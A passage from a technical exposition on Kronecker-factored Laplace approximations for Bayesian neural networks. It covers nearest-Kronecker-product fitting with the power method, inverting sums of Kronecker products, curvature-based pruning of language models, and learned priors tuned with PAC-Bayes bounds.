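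Lee and colleagues prove that, when they keep all eigenvalues, their matrix is at least as close to a layer's exact Fisher matrix as the eigenvalue-corrected approximation is, and therefore at least as close as KFAC. Its diagonal is exact at any rank. After truncation, the guarantee for the whole matrix holds only if all the removed eigenvalues of the approximation are zero. These results don't cover correlations between layers or the quality of predictions.

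### The experiments of Lee and colleagues

They first measured the error of the approximate matrices on nine small regression datasets from the UCI repository, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units, which are small enough to compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix. KFAC's normalised off-diagonal error ranged from 0.59 to 0.78, where 0 is perfect. Eigenvalue correction reduced it to between 0.47 and 0.54. However, the correction increased the error on the diagonal for eight of the nine datasets, which is a good reason to restore the exact diagonal. With 95% of the ranks removed, the sparse form had a lower off-diagonal error than KFAC on five datasets and a higher one on four.

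On a toy regression, Lee and colleagues compared the predictions with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that served as the reference. The KFAC posterior was too uncertain even where there were training data, and the sparse form came closest to the reference. They also used a small network's uncertainty to choose which examples to train it on next. On Boston housing prices, the average root-mean-square error over the run was 6.0 to 6.2, depending on the rank, against 6.45 with random selection. Random selection was the only baseline, so the test does not show an advantage over KFAC.

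For classification they used CIFAR-10, again with house numbers as unfamiliar inputs, and ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. They overtrained the CIFAR-10 network to make it overconfident. The table gives calibration errors, the normalised entropy of predictions on the house numbers (higher is better) and the size of the stored matrices for ResNet-18, the smaller of two ImageNet residual networks discussed here.

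| Posterior | CIFAR-10 calibration error | Entropy on house numbers | ImageNet calibration error, ResNet-18 | Storage, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 8.2% | 0.25 | 2.38% | – |
| Diagonal | 3.6% | 0.41 | 1.72% | 45 MB |
| KFAC | 3.5% | 0.41 | 1.83% | 362 MB |
| Eigenvalue-corrected | 3.4% | 0.42 | 1.61% | 407 MB |
| Sparse information form | 0.8% | 0.43 | 1.58% | 47 MB |

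The CIFAR-10 calibration error of 0.8% stands out, but the posteriors' differences in entropy are small compared with the spread across images, which has a standard deviation of about 0.2. Every Laplace variant also benefited from extensive tuning. Lee and colleagues report the best of 300 hyperparameter settings per method on the small tasks and searched 100 random settings on ImageNet. They also tuned $N$, the size of the training set. Changing $N$ together with the prior precision has the same effect as a temperature, so these posteriors were not necessarily as wide as Bayes' rule would make them.

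On ImageNet, the gains from more accurate matrix approximations nearly disappear. The sparse form used rank 100, and computing the corrected eigenvalues and the diagonal took about eight hours on one GPU. All the Laplace variants separated photographs from out-of-distribution paintings almost equally well, and the diagonal variant performed about as well as KFAC. Lee and colleagues state that a smaller Frobenius error did not improve uncertainty estimates at this scale, and attribute this to the tuned hyperparameters.

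They also compared their method with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training. On ResNet-18, SWAG had a calibration error of 2.68%, worse than the ordinary network's. On the larger ResNet-50, its error was 1.48%, practically the same as the sparse form's 1.46%, but it did not separate the paintings from the photographs. The sparse form did separate them, though it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network (75.9% against 76.4%).

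Lee and colleagues call the diagonal posterior a strong alternative in practice. They recommend their own form for devices with little memory, such as drones and medical instruments, when the application needs correlations between weights. Their form takes 105 MB for ResNet-50, compared with 587 MB for KFAC and 97 MB for the diagonal.

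## Sums of Kronecker products and how they are computed with

KFAC and its corrections start from one Kronecker product per layer, but the precision matrices they approximate are sums of such products. A sum is easy to store and multiply but harder to invert, and both sampling weights from the posterior and computing the variance of a linearised prediction require the inverse.

### Where the sums come from

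The previous section had two examples of sums of Kronecker products. A layer's exact Fisher matrix is a sum with one product for each training example. Adding an isotropic prior to KFAC's single product gives a sum of two, because the identity matrix for a whole layer is itself a Kronecker product, $I\otimes I$.

Training on several tasks in sequence adds more. Suppose the posterior from one dataset serves as the prior for the next. Bayes' rule multiplies densities, so for Gaussians the precision matrices add up. With the number of examples absorbed into the factors, the precision after two tasks is

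$$A_0\otimes B_0+A_1\otimes B_1+\tau\,I\otimes I,$$

and every further task contributes another product.

The rule for inverting a single product does not apply to any of these sums. Conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only matrix-vector products, can still solve linear systems, but it handles only one vector at a time. *Efficient Approximations of the Fisher Matrix in Neural Networks* (Koroko, Anciaux-Sedrakian and colleagues, 2022) says the method requires a lot of computation because it takes many iterations to reach an acceptable accuracy.

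### Two products can be inverted exactly

One product plus a multiple of the identity is the easy case, because the eigendecomposition from the previous section inverts it exactly.

Two general products, $A\otimes B+C\otimes D$, usually have no eigenvectors in common. There is still an exact method if $A$ and $B$ are positive definite. Koroko and colleagues take it from Martens and Grosse's original work on KFAC. It first rescales the problem so that the first product becomes the identity, which brings back the easy case. Compute the eigendecompositions

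$$A^{-1/2}CA^{-1/2}=E_1S_1E_1^\top,\qquad B^{-1/2}DB^{-1/2}=E_2S_2E_2^\top,$$

and set $K_1=A^{-1/2}E_1$ and $K_2=B^{-1/2}E_2$. Then $K_1$ turns $A$ into the identity and $C$ into the diagonal matrix $S_1$, in the sense that $K_1^\top AK_1=I$ and $K_1^\top CK_1=S_1$. The matrix $K_2$ does the same for $B$ and $D$. The inverse of the sum is therefore

$$(A\otimes B+C\otimes D)^{-1}=(K_1\otimes K_2)\,(I+S_1\otimes S_2)^{-1}\,(K_1\otimes K_2)^\top.$$

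The matrix in the middle is diagonal. Its square root gives samples: with $s_j$ and $t_i$ the diagonal entries of $S_1$ and $S_2$, and $Z$ a matrix of independent standard normal numbers,

$$W=W^*+K_2\,Y\,K_1^\top,\qquad Y_{ij}=\frac{Z_{ij}}{\sqrt{1+s_jt_i}}.$$

If the layer has $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, the work grows with $d^3$ and the memory with $d^2$, as for a single product.

$K_1$ and $K_2$ are generally not orthogonal, since $K_1K_1^\top=A^{-1}$, and this matters when implementing the method. *The LLM Surgeon* (van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) calls them orthogonal and puts the same outer matrices around the sum and around its inverse. That is correct only if $A$ and $B$ are identity matrices (up to scaling). Otherwise the sum itself has $K_1^{-\top}\otimes K_2^{-\top}$ on the outside.

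Although the inverse has this compact form, writing it as a sum of Kronecker products for a 1,000 by 1,000 layer takes 1,000 terms if the $s_j$ are all different and non-zero, and the $t_i$ are too. A precision matrix that is a sum of two Kronecker products can therefore describe a far richer covariance than a matrix normal distribution can.

The method works for sums of two Kronecker products because a suitable $K_1$ can diagonalise two symmetric matrices at once, but in general not a third. With two tasks and an isotropic prior, $K_1$ would have to diagonalise $A_0$, $A_1$ and $I$ together, which is possible only if $A_0$ and $A_1$ share their eigenvectors. There is no reason to expect this when the factors come from different datasets, so sums of three or more products usually require some approximation.

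### From a Kronecker product to a rank-one matrix

The obvious approximation is the nearest Kronecker product, the pair $\hat A,\hat B$ that minimises

$$\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^K A_k\otimes B_k-\hat A\otimes\hat B\Big\|_F .$$

Charles Van Loan and Nikos Pitsianis showed in 1993 that this problem, which looks awkward because the unknowns multiply each other, is equivalent to a familiar one. Cai, Chen and Xiao (2019) explain the argument clearly in *KoPA*; it only rearranges matrix entries.

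Cut the large matrix $F$ into blocks of the size of $\hat B$. Write the entries of each block out in a single row, and stack these rows into a new matrix $\mathcal R(F)$. In $A\otimes B$, the block at position $(i,j)$ is $A_{ij}B$, so its row is $A_{ij}$ times the row for $B$. All rows are multiples of one another, and

$$\mathcal R(A\otimes B)=\text{vec}(A)\,\text{vec}(B)^\top,$$

a matrix of rank one. For example, the matrix with blocks $2B$, $B$, $B$ and $3B$ from the previous section becomes four copies of one row, multiplied by 2, 1, 1 and 3.

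$\mathcal R(F)$ has the same entries as $F$ in a different arrangement, so the sum of their squares is the same. The distance between $F$ and $\hat A\otimes\hat B$ therefore equals the distance between $\mathcal R(F)$ and $\text{vec}(\hat A)\text{vec}(\hat B)^\top$. This means we can find the nearest Kronecker product to $F$ by finding the nearest rank-one matrix to $\mathcal R(F)$, which the singular value decomposition provides. If $\mathcal R(F)=\sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top$ with $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, then reshaping $u_1$ into a matrix gives $\hat A$, and reshaping $\sigma_1v_1$ gives $\hat B$. The remaining error is $\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+\sigma_3^2+\dots}$.

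A matrix can have full rank even when its rearrangement has rank one. If $A$ and $B$ are invertible, for example, so is $A\otimes B$, but $\mathcal R(A\otimes B)$ has rank one. Cai and colleagues compare the two kinds of rank-one approximation on a 512 by 512 pixel grey-scale portrait. The best ordinary rank-one approximation captures 28% of the variation, while a single Kronecker product with the same number of parameters captures 72%.

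The rank of $\mathcal R(F)$ is also the smallest number of Kronecker products that add up to $F$, and it can be much smaller than the number of training examples. In the last layer of a ten-class classifier, the gradient matrices are symmetric and ten by ten, so each has only 55 free entries. The exact Fisher matrix therefore needs at most 55 products, whether there are 50,000 examples or a million. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the same argument gives an upper bound of 500,500 products, which is too large to be useful.

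### The power method

A direct singular value decomposition of $\mathcal R(F)$ is infeasible for a large layer. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the matrix is a million by a million. *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Schnaus, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the power method, which finds only the leading singular vectors and never forms the large matrix. The paper uses this method to merge the Kronecker products that accumulate when an old posterior becomes a new prior.

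Their first lemma is the equality of distances above, stated for a sum of $K$ products:

$$\Big\|\sum_k A_k\otimes B_k-\hat A\otimes\hat B\Big\|_F=\Big\|\sum_k\text{vec}(A_k)\text{vec}(B_k)^\top-\text{vec}(\hat A)\text{vec}(\hat B)^\top\Big\|_F .$$

The right-hand side is useful because multiplying $\sum_k\text{vec}(A_k)\text{vec}(B_k)^\top$ by a vector only requires inner products between small matrices. Write $\langle X,Y\rangle$ for the sum of the products of corresponding entries of $X$ and $Y$. The algorithm begins with a random $\hat A$, scaled to Frobenius norm one, and repeats two steps:

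$$\hat B\leftarrow\sum_{k=1}^K\langle A_k,\hat A\rangle\,B_k,\qquad \hat A\leftarrow\sum_{k=1}^K\langle B_k,\hat B\rangle\,A_k,$$

scaling the result to norm one each time. In other words, the new $\hat B$ is a weighted sum of the given $B_k$, with more weight on those whose partner $A_k$ resembles the current $\hat A$. The loop ends when $\hat A$ changes by less than $10^{-5}$, or after 100 rounds. A last computation of $\hat B$, this time without scaling, restores the size of the product.

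A small example shows how quickly this can work. Let the data contribute $\text{diag}(4,1)\otimes\text{diag}(2,1)=\text{diag}(8,4,2,1)$ and the prior contribute the identity, so that the exact precision is $\text{diag}(9,5,3,2)$. Start from $\hat A=\text{diag}(1,1)$ and leave out the scaling, which does not affect the proportions. The inner products with $\text{diag}(4,1)$ and with the identity are 5 and 2, so

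$$\hat B=5\,\text{diag}(2,1)+2\,\text{diag}(1,1)=\text{diag}(12,7).$$

The inner products of this $\hat B$ with $\text{diag}(2,1)$ and the identity are 31 and 19, which gives

$$\hat A=31\,\text{diag}(4,1)+19\,\text{diag}(1,1)=\text{diag}(143,50).$$

Scaling $\hat A$ to norm one and recomputing $\hat B$ gives the product $\text{diag}(8.95,5.08,3.13,1.78)$. After one round, every entry is within 0.01 of the final answer, $\text{diag}(8.96,5.08,3.13,1.77)$.

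Schnaus and colleagues show in their second lemma when this works in general. If $\sigma_1>\sigma_2$, the nearest product is unique except that both factors may change sign, and the algorithm converges to it from almost every random start. Each round multiplies the unwanted part by about $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$. In the example, the singular values are 10.91 and 0.28, so this factor is below 0.001.

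If the two largest singular values are equal, the algorithm may not converge to a meaningful result. In the previous section's example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs had the exact Fisher matrix $\text{diag}(1,0,0,1)$, for which both singular values are 1. KFAC's answer, one half for every weight, is a nearest product with a relative error of 71%. But $\text{diag}(1,0,0,0)$ has the same error and assigns no information to the last weight. $\text{diag}(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is also equally near, and it is not a valid precision matrix. The random start determines which of these the algorithm returns. Schnaus and colleagues remark that without a gap the result still lies, with high probability, among the directions with large singular values, so the fit is good by the Frobenius measure, but this does not constrain its sign.

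The remedy is to start from a positive semi-definite matrix, such as the identity. If the given factors are also positive semi-definite, every weight $\langle A_k,\hat A\rangle$ is nonnegative, so $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ remain positive semi-definite throughout. Koroko and colleagues prove that every Fisher matrix has a nearest Kronecker product whose factors are positive semi-definite.

If the factors are $d_A\times d_A$ and $d_B\times d_B$, each round of merging $K$ products takes on the order of $K(d_A^2+d_B^2)$ operations, and the memory is of the same order. Merging three products in a 1,000 by 1,000 layer means storing a few million numbers and doing at most about a billion operations over 100 rounds, which is comparable to inverting one factor. Since merging a few products takes so little compute, the main concern is how good the merged product is as a posterior.

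### Errors where the precision is small

In the example with exact precision $\text{diag}(9,5,3,2)$, the nearest product has a relative Frobenius error of 2.5%. The common shortcut of adding part of the prior to each factor gives $\text{diag}(5,2)\otimes\text{diag}(3,2)=\text{diag}(15,10,6,4)$, an error of 79%. The posterior's variances are the reciprocals of these precisions:

| Exact precision | Exact variance | Variance from the nearest product | Variance from adding to each factor |
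|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.197 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.320 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.564 | 0.250 |

The nearest product is clearly better, but its relative errors are uneven. The largest precision is off by 0.5% and the smallest by 11%, which makes the largest variance 13% too big. The Frobenius norm adds up squared absolute errors, so an error of 0.2 counts the same whether the precision is 2 or 2,000, even though it changes the variance far more when the precision is 2. The fit is therefore least accurate in the directions where the posterior is widest, which are the ones a Bayesian network is meant to identify.

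Replacing the sum with its nearest Kronecker product can go badly wrong with more realistic numbers. Let both factors be $\text{diag}(100,0)$, so that the data determine one direction very well and the other three not at all, and let the prior precision be 1. The exact precisions are 10,001, 1, 1 and 1. The nearest Kronecker product has precisions of about 10,001, 1, 1 and 0.0001. Its relative Frobenius error is only 0.01%, but it almost removes the prior in the last direction, where the variance becomes 10,000 instead of 1. Adding part of the prior to each factor instead gives precisions of 10,201, 101, 101 and 1. The Frobenius error is then about 240 times larger, and two variances are about a hundred times too small. Neither approximation is acceptable, but the huge variance is likely to do more harm to a sampled network.

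This situation is realistic, because most of the Fisher eigenvalues of a large network are close to zero. The simplest protection is to keep the prior out of the merger. With one task, no merging is needed, because the eigendecomposition handles $A\otimes B+\tau I$ exactly. With several tasks, one can merge only the products that come from data into $\hat A\otimes\hat B$ and then add $\tau I$ exactly. Since $\hat A\otimes\hat B$ is positive semi-definite, no direction can then have a variance above $1/\tau$. Schnaus and colleagues instead merge the prior too, so the result remains a matrix normal distribution, which is a convenient prior for the next task.

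### How much closer the nearest product is

Schnaus and colleagues measured the gain on random matrices. For each trial, they filled two square matrices with standard normal numbers, multiplied each by its transpose to make it positive semi-definite, and added a tiny multiple of the identity. With the resulting matrices $A$ and $B$, they approximated $A\otimes B+\tau I$ by a single Kronecker product in two ways, using the power method and adding $\sqrt\tau I$ to each factor. The matrices ranged in size from 2 by 2 to 20 by 20 and in scale from $10^{-5}$ to $10^4$, and the prior precision $\tau$ ranged from $10^{-10}$ to 1, with 100 random seeds for each setting.

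The mean relative Frobenius error was 0.010 for the power method and 0.102 for adding to the factors. The reported spreads, 0.031 and 0.229, are larger than the means, so both averages combine many small errors with some much larger ones. Both methods are nearly exact, for example, when the prior is negligible next to the data.

The power method minimises the quantity that the test measures, so it was almost certain to do better, and only the size of the gap, a factor of ten on average, is informative. The matrix $A\otimes B+\tau I$ is also an odd test case, because it can be inverted exactly with almost no extra computation. Random matrices with at most 20 rows are a weak guide to the factors of a trained network, which have hundreds or thousands of rows and a few dominant eigenvalues. The test also measures errors in the precision matrix. As the examples above show, a small error there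 can accompany a large one in the covariance, and Schnaus and colleagues did not report the covariance error for these matrices.

A second test, closer to the intended problem, merges between two and nine products with 5 by 5 factors, where one product is a multiple of the identity. As the number of products grew, the power method's error remained low, while the error from summing the $A_k$ and the $B_k$ separately rose considerably. The latter error rises because $(\sum_kA_k)\otimes(\sum_kB_k)$ pairs every input factor with every gradient factor, so nine products turn into 81. If all nine were identical, the precision would be nine times too large, a relative error of 800%, while the nearest Kronecker product would be exact. This is a strong reason not to add the factors separately when a posterior is carried through a series of tasks.

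### Fitting one product to the examples

The same algorithm can replace KFAC itself. Koroko and colleagues apply the power method directly to the sum over training examples. In each round they compute

$$\hat A\;\propto\;\sum_{n}(g_n^\top\hat B\,g_n)\;a_na_n^\top,\qquad \hat B\;\propto\;\sum_{n}(a_n^\top\hat A\,a_n)\;g_ng_n^\top,$$

where each $g_n$ comes from a label drawn from the model's prediction. These formulas show what KFAC leaves out. KFAC gives every example the same weight in the input factor. Here an example counts for more if its gradient is large, and confidently classified examples, whose gradients are tiny, count for little.

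Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. The first example activates only the first input and has a squared gradient of 1, and the second activates only the second input and has a squared gradient of 0.01. The exact Fisher matrix is $\text{diag}(1,0.01)$. KFAC gives both weights a precision of 0.505, which is about fifty times the exact value for the second weight. The nearest Kronecker product equals the exact Fisher matrix, because with a single output the gradient factor is a scalar and the input factor can be any matrix.

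Dominik Schnaus, Jongseok Lee and Rudolph Triebel proposed a similar method in 2021, called Kronecker-factored optimal curvature. It finds the best pair of factors for each batch of data with a scalable version of the power method. It treats convolutional layers in the same way as fully connected ones, which avoids the additional independence assumptions that KFAC makes for weights shared across an image. They report that the result is usually closer to the Fisher matrix than KFAC in Frobenius norm and takes about as long as one more pass through the training data. They used it for all the Fisher matrices in their 2023 experiments. The best factors for each batch are not the best for the whole dataset, because the products from different batches again form a sum.

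Koroko and colleagues wanted to speed up training rather than build posteriors, but they also measured how closely their approximations matched the exact Fisher matrix. They trained three autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it, on handwritten digits, faces and drawn curves. Throughout training, they computed the current batch's exact Fisher matrix for the fifth layer of each network, which has between about 1,300 and 15,500 weights. In all three networks, the nearest Kronecker product was closer to this matrix than KFAC was, both in Frobenius norm and in its eigenvalues. On the digits, KFAC's relative error peaked at about 6.5, whereas a matrix of zeros would have had an error of 1. However, training with the nearest product reduced the loss no faster than training with KFAC.

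The fit also takes more computation. Koroko and colleagues count about $2md^2$ operations per layer to compute KFAC's factors for a batch of $m$ examples, and $4kmd^2$ for the power method, where the number of rounds $k$ is in the tens, so the fit takes at least twenty times as many operations. They reduce the added work by refitting only every 100 training steps and starting from the previous solution. The extra computation matters less for a Laplace approximation, which needs the fit only once, at the trained weights.

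### Keeping more than one product

If one product fits poorly, one can keep the two largest singular values of $\mathcal R(F)$ instead of one and approximate the layer by $A\otimes B+C\otimes D$. Koroko and colleagues compare three ways of finding the second product:

- Deflation fits the nearest product, subtracts it from the Fisher matrix and fits the nearest product to what remains.
- Lanczos bidiagonalisation, a standard algorithm for large matrices, looks for both at once.
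- "KFAC-corrected" keeps KFAC's product as it is and fits only the second one, to KFAC's error.

Deflation and Lanczos should in theory give the same answer, the best possible sum of two products. In practice, deflation converged much faster than Lanczos and gave the closest fit of all the methods on each autoencoder. All three also trained the networks considerably faster than KFAC, in both time and passes through the data. The better single product had brought no such gain, so the improvement must come from the second term. Koroko and colleagues conclude that higher ranks work better and suggest raising the rank further if the extra computation is not prohibitive.

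The second product, $C\otimes D$, is a difficulty for a posterior because it always has negative eigenvalues. The singular vectors of $\mathcal R(F)$ are orthogonal, so the folded matrices satisfy $\text{tr}(AC)=0$ and $\text{tr}(BD)=0$. If $A$ is positive definite, $C$ can satisfy this only by having both positive and negative eigenvalues, and the same holds for $B$ and $D$. In the example with precision $\text{diag}(9,5,3,2)$, the second product is about $\text{diag}(0.04,-0.08,-0.13,0.23)$, which subtracts precision where the first product had too much.

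No harm comes of this as long as the sum is complete, since all the terms together give back the Fisher matrix. A sum cut off early may not be positive definite. Take a layer with three inputs and three outputs and a diagonal Fisher matrix. Arrange the nine precisions in a grid, with a row for each input and a column for each output:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&2&1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1.85&1.21&-0.15\\1.21&1.71&1.21\\-0.15&1.21&1.85\end{pmatrix}.$$

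The right-hand grid is the best approximation by two Kronecker products. Its relative error is only 15%, but two weights about which the data contain no information now have negative precision, which is impossible for a Gaussian. A prior precision of 1 would be large enough to correct this, but 0.1 would not. The exact inversion method detects the problem, because the sum is positive definite only if $1+s_jt_i$ is positive for every pair. This check is unnecessary for a single nearest product.

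Adding the prior to a two-product approximation of the Fisher matrix gives a sum of three Kronecker products, which again cannot be inverted exactly from its factors. Fitting two products to the Fisher matrix and the prior together avoids this, but minimizing the Frobenius error may again approximate the prior poorly in directions where the data provide little information. Using one product for the Fisher matrix and keeping the prior separate approximates the curvature less accurately, but the result can be inverted exactly and is always positive definite.

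There has been at least one attempt to use two products on large language models. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues use the curvature to prune such models, that is, to remove weights while damaging the predictions as little as possible. Their estimate of the damage from removing weight $\theta_k$ is

$$\frac12\,\frac{\theta_k^2}{[F^{-1}]_{kk}}.$$

In the Laplace approximation, $[F^{-1}]_{kk}$ is the variance of weight $k$ if we leave out the prior, so the estimate is half the square of the weight's distance from zero, measured in standard deviations. Pruning therefore tests the posterior's variances indirectly, but it does not test the uncertainty of predictions.

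In an appendix, van der Ouderaa and colleagues derive the two-product version of their method, using deflation and the power method to find the factors. They also illustrate that a sum of more products approximates a Fisher matrix more closely, but memory grows in proportion to the number of products. Every round of the power method also needs all the inputs and gradients again, whereas KFAC can add up its two factors in one pass and discard each example afterwards. They call finding the products without storing the examples largely an open research problem. They work around it by pruning in up to 40 small steps and running one round of the power method at each, starting from the previous step's factors.

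They found that the second product either did not improve the pruned models or was too slow, so they used a single KFAC product for their main results. Even that took 17 hours on four H100 GPUs for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. When half of that model was removed in whole rows and columns, using the correlations between weights in the single product gave a perplexity of 15.4 on Wikipedia text, compared with 46.6 when all correlations were ignored. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better; the full model had 5.1.) They give no figures for the two-product version, so readers cannot tell in which cases it brought no benefit and in which it was only too slow.

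## The posterior of a pre-trained network as the prior for a new task

People usually adapt a pre-trained network by fine-tuning it, or continuing to train it on the new task. Pre-training then determines the starting point but not the loss, where the prior is still an isotropic Gaussian around zero. That prior has the same variance for every weight, so it contains no information about which weights matter. Schnaus and colleagues replace it with the posterior from a large source task, which is narrow in the directions that the source data determine and wide in the others. If the two tasks are related, a few examples of the new one may be enough, because they are only needed to determine the directions that the source data did not.

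### Two Laplace approximations in a row

The procedure starts with ordinary training on the source data $\mathcal D_0$, with an isotropic prior of precision $\tau$. This gives weights $\theta_0$ and a Fisher matrix $F_0$ with one Kronecker product per layer. The resulting posterior, $\mathcal N(\theta_0,Q_0^{-1})$ with $Q_0=F_0+\tau I$, becomes the prior for the target data $\mathcal D_1$. Training on the target task then minimises

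$$-\log p(\mathcal D_1\mid\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top Q_0\,(\theta-\theta_0).$$

At the minimum $\theta_1$, a second Laplace approximation adds the Fisher matrix $F_1$ of the target data. With a temperature $T$, the new posterior is

$$\mathcal N\big(\theta_1,\;T\,(F_1+F_0+\tau I)^{-1}\big).$$

Suppose $\tau=1$ and two weights have source curvatures of 999 and zero. Moving the first weight by 0.1 from its pre-trained value adds a quadratic penalty of 5 to the loss, so the move lowers the total loss only if it makes the target labels more than about 150 times as likely. Moving the second by the same amount adds 0.005. Ordinary weight decay would treat the two weights alike and pull both towards zero.

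The penalty requires little extra computation. For a layer with input factor $A$ and gradient factor $B$, it needs the product $B(W-W_0)A$, which involves only small matrices. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a diagonal version, called elastic weight consolidation, to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks.

The precision of the new posterior is a sum of three Kronecker products per layer, which the power method from the previous section merges into one. A more basic difficulty is that $F_0$ is a sum over the source examples, so a prior from a million photographs can outweigh a few hundred target examples, even though certainty about the best weights for one task does not carry over to another.

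### Scales from a PAC-Bayes bound

Schnaus and colleagues therefore give each layer three adjustable scales, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $T$, and write its posterior precision as

$$Q_1=\frac1T\,(\beta F_1+\alpha Q_0).$$

A small $\alpha$ weakens the source information, a large $\beta$ counts the target examples more than once, and a small $T$ narrows the whole distribution. Only the ratios $\alpha/T$ and $\beta/T$ matter, so one of the three is redundant, but the optimisation was easier with all three. ResNet-50 has about fifty layers and so about 150 scales, which is far too many for a grid search, so the scales are chosen by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound.

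Such a bound is an upper limit on the expected error of networks drawn from the posterior. It holds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over the random choice of training set, and for all posteriors at once, so one may pick the posterior after seeing the data. The prior, however, must not depend on the target data, which is why the two tasks must not share examples. David McAllester's bound is

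$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\; e+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2\sqrt N/\varepsilon)}{2N}},$$

where $e$ is the average training error of the sampled networks and $N$ is the number of target examples. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Olivier Catoni's bound combines the same quantities differently and is tighter when KL is large relative to $N$:

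$$\inf_{c>0}\;\frac{1-\exp\!\big(-c\,e-(\mathrm{KL}+\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon)/N\big)}{1-\exp(-c)}.$$

KL grows with the number of weights, which is a problem for large networks. If the posterior has the same mean as the prior but a tenth of its standard deviation, each weight adds 1.8 to KL. With a million weights and 100,000 examples, the square root in McAllester's bound is 3, which limits the error to 300%. Such a bound is called vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. A learned prior can help because it is narrow in many directions and its mean is close to good weights.

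Since both distributions are Gaussian, the divergence has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{tr}(Q_0Q_1^{-1})-P+\ln\frac{\det Q_1}{\det Q_0}+(\theta_1-\theta_0)^\top Q_0(\theta_1-\theta_0)\Big],$$

where $P$ is the number of weights. The training error $e$ is harder, since measuring it would require running many sampled networks on all the data every time a scale changes. Schnaus and colleagues replace it in three steps:

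1. If a prediction is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so $-\log p/\ln 2$ is at least 1. If the prediction is right, this quantity is at least 0. The error rate is therefore at most the average negative log-likelihood divided by $\ln 2$.
2. A second-order expansion around $\theta_1$, with the Fisher matrix as the curvature, approximates the log-likelihood of a sampled network. The first-order term averages to zero because the samples are centred on $\theta_1$.
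3. The average of the remaining quadratic term is a trace.

The result is

$$e\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{N\ln2}\Big[-\log p(\mathcal D_1\mid\theta_1)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(F_1Q_1^{-1})\Big].$$

Once the Laplace approximation is complete, gradient descent can adjust the scales without another pass through the data or a validation set, because all the quantities it needs are available.

The first step of the approximation counts a correct prediction with probability 0.6 as 0.74 of an error. The second step can overestimate or underestimate, so the minimised value is not a guaranteed bound. A guarantee requires evaluating the original bound for the chosen posterior. In a small test with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shared by all layers, the original bound was lower than the approximation, but both had their minima at similar settings.

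One can work out which scales minimise the McAllester objective. Choose coordinates in which $Q_0$ is the identity and $F_1$ is diagonal, and let $\lambda$ be the target curvature along one of the axes. The posterior variance along this axis is $v=T/(\alpha+\beta\lambda)$. It adds $\lambda v/2$ to the bracket in the error term and $(v-1-\ln v)/2$ to the divergence. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives

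$$\frac1v=1+\frac{4R}{\ln 2}\,\lambda,$$

where $R$ is the square root in McAllester's bound. Bayes' rule would give $1/v=1+\lambda$. At the exact optimum, then, $\alpha/T=1$ and $\beta/T=4R/\ln2$ in every layer, and a single number could replace all the layerwise scales. A non-vacuous bound needs $R<1$, so it never counts a target example more than about 5.8 times. Nor does the optimum ever weaken the source prior, because the divergence is measured from that prior. If the source task is a poor guide to the target, minimising this bound does not correct for it.

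### Moving the weights as well

A variant called frequentist projection also trains the weights on the bound. The Fisher matrix $F_1$ is unknown until training ends, so Schnaus and colleagues leave out the terms that contain it. For McAllester's bound they minimise

$$-\frac{\log p(\mathcal D_1\mid\theta)}{N\ln2}+\sqrt{\frac{\frac1{2T}(\theta-\theta_0)^\top Q_0(\theta-\theta_0)+\text{constant}}{2N}}.$$

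This penalty uses the same distance from the pre-trained weights as the ordinary penalty, but puts it under a square root. Far from $\theta_0$, it grows linearly instead of quadratically, so it penalizes large changes less than a Gaussian prior does. For Catoni's bound, the method alternates between improving the weights and $c$. The resulting weights are not at the peak of the posterior, so the Gaussian around them is no longer strictly a Laplace approximation.

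### From handwritten digits to printed letters

In their smallest experiments, Schnaus and colleagues used LeNet-5, an early convolutional network. They learned the prior on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and computed the posterior on NotMNIST, which has the letters A to J in many typefaces. They compared the learned prior with two isotropic priors, one centred on zero and the other on the pre-trained weights. The comparison with the second matters more because it separates the benefit of the learned covariance from that of the mean.

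Learning the prior improved the bound, and scaling the curvature improved it further. Frequentist projection then brought it to 0.885 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, which means that, with 90% probability over training sets, the sampled networks misclassify at most 88.5% of new letters on average. Random guessing among ten classes has an error of 90%, so the bound is almost useless as a guarantee, though it is technically non-vacuous. The scaled posterior also had a better bound than the one chosen by a grid search over 2,106 combinations of scales shared by all layers, but that search selected for the highest validation accuracy rather than the lowest bound.

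More encouragingly, the network needed roughly a tenth as many letters per class with the learned prior to match the accuracy of either isotropic prior. The advantage was larger at higher temperatures and with weaker weight decay. With strong weight decay, the isotropic part $\tau I$ dominates $Q_0$ and the learned prior loses most of its structure. The isotropic priors had only three weight-decay settings, so it is unclear how much of the tenfold gap better tuning would close.

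The learned prior also reduced the cold posterior effect in this experiment. The best temperature was still below one, but closer to it than with either isotropic prior, and the result depended less on weight decay.

The ImageNet results were less clear. Schnaus and colleagues learned a prior for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, used it for CIFAR-10, and compared it with an isotropic prior around the same pre-trained weights. The learned prior gave a higher maximum accuracy. It reduced the cold posterior effect at a weight decay of $10^{-5}$, but the effect remained strong at $10^{-3}$.

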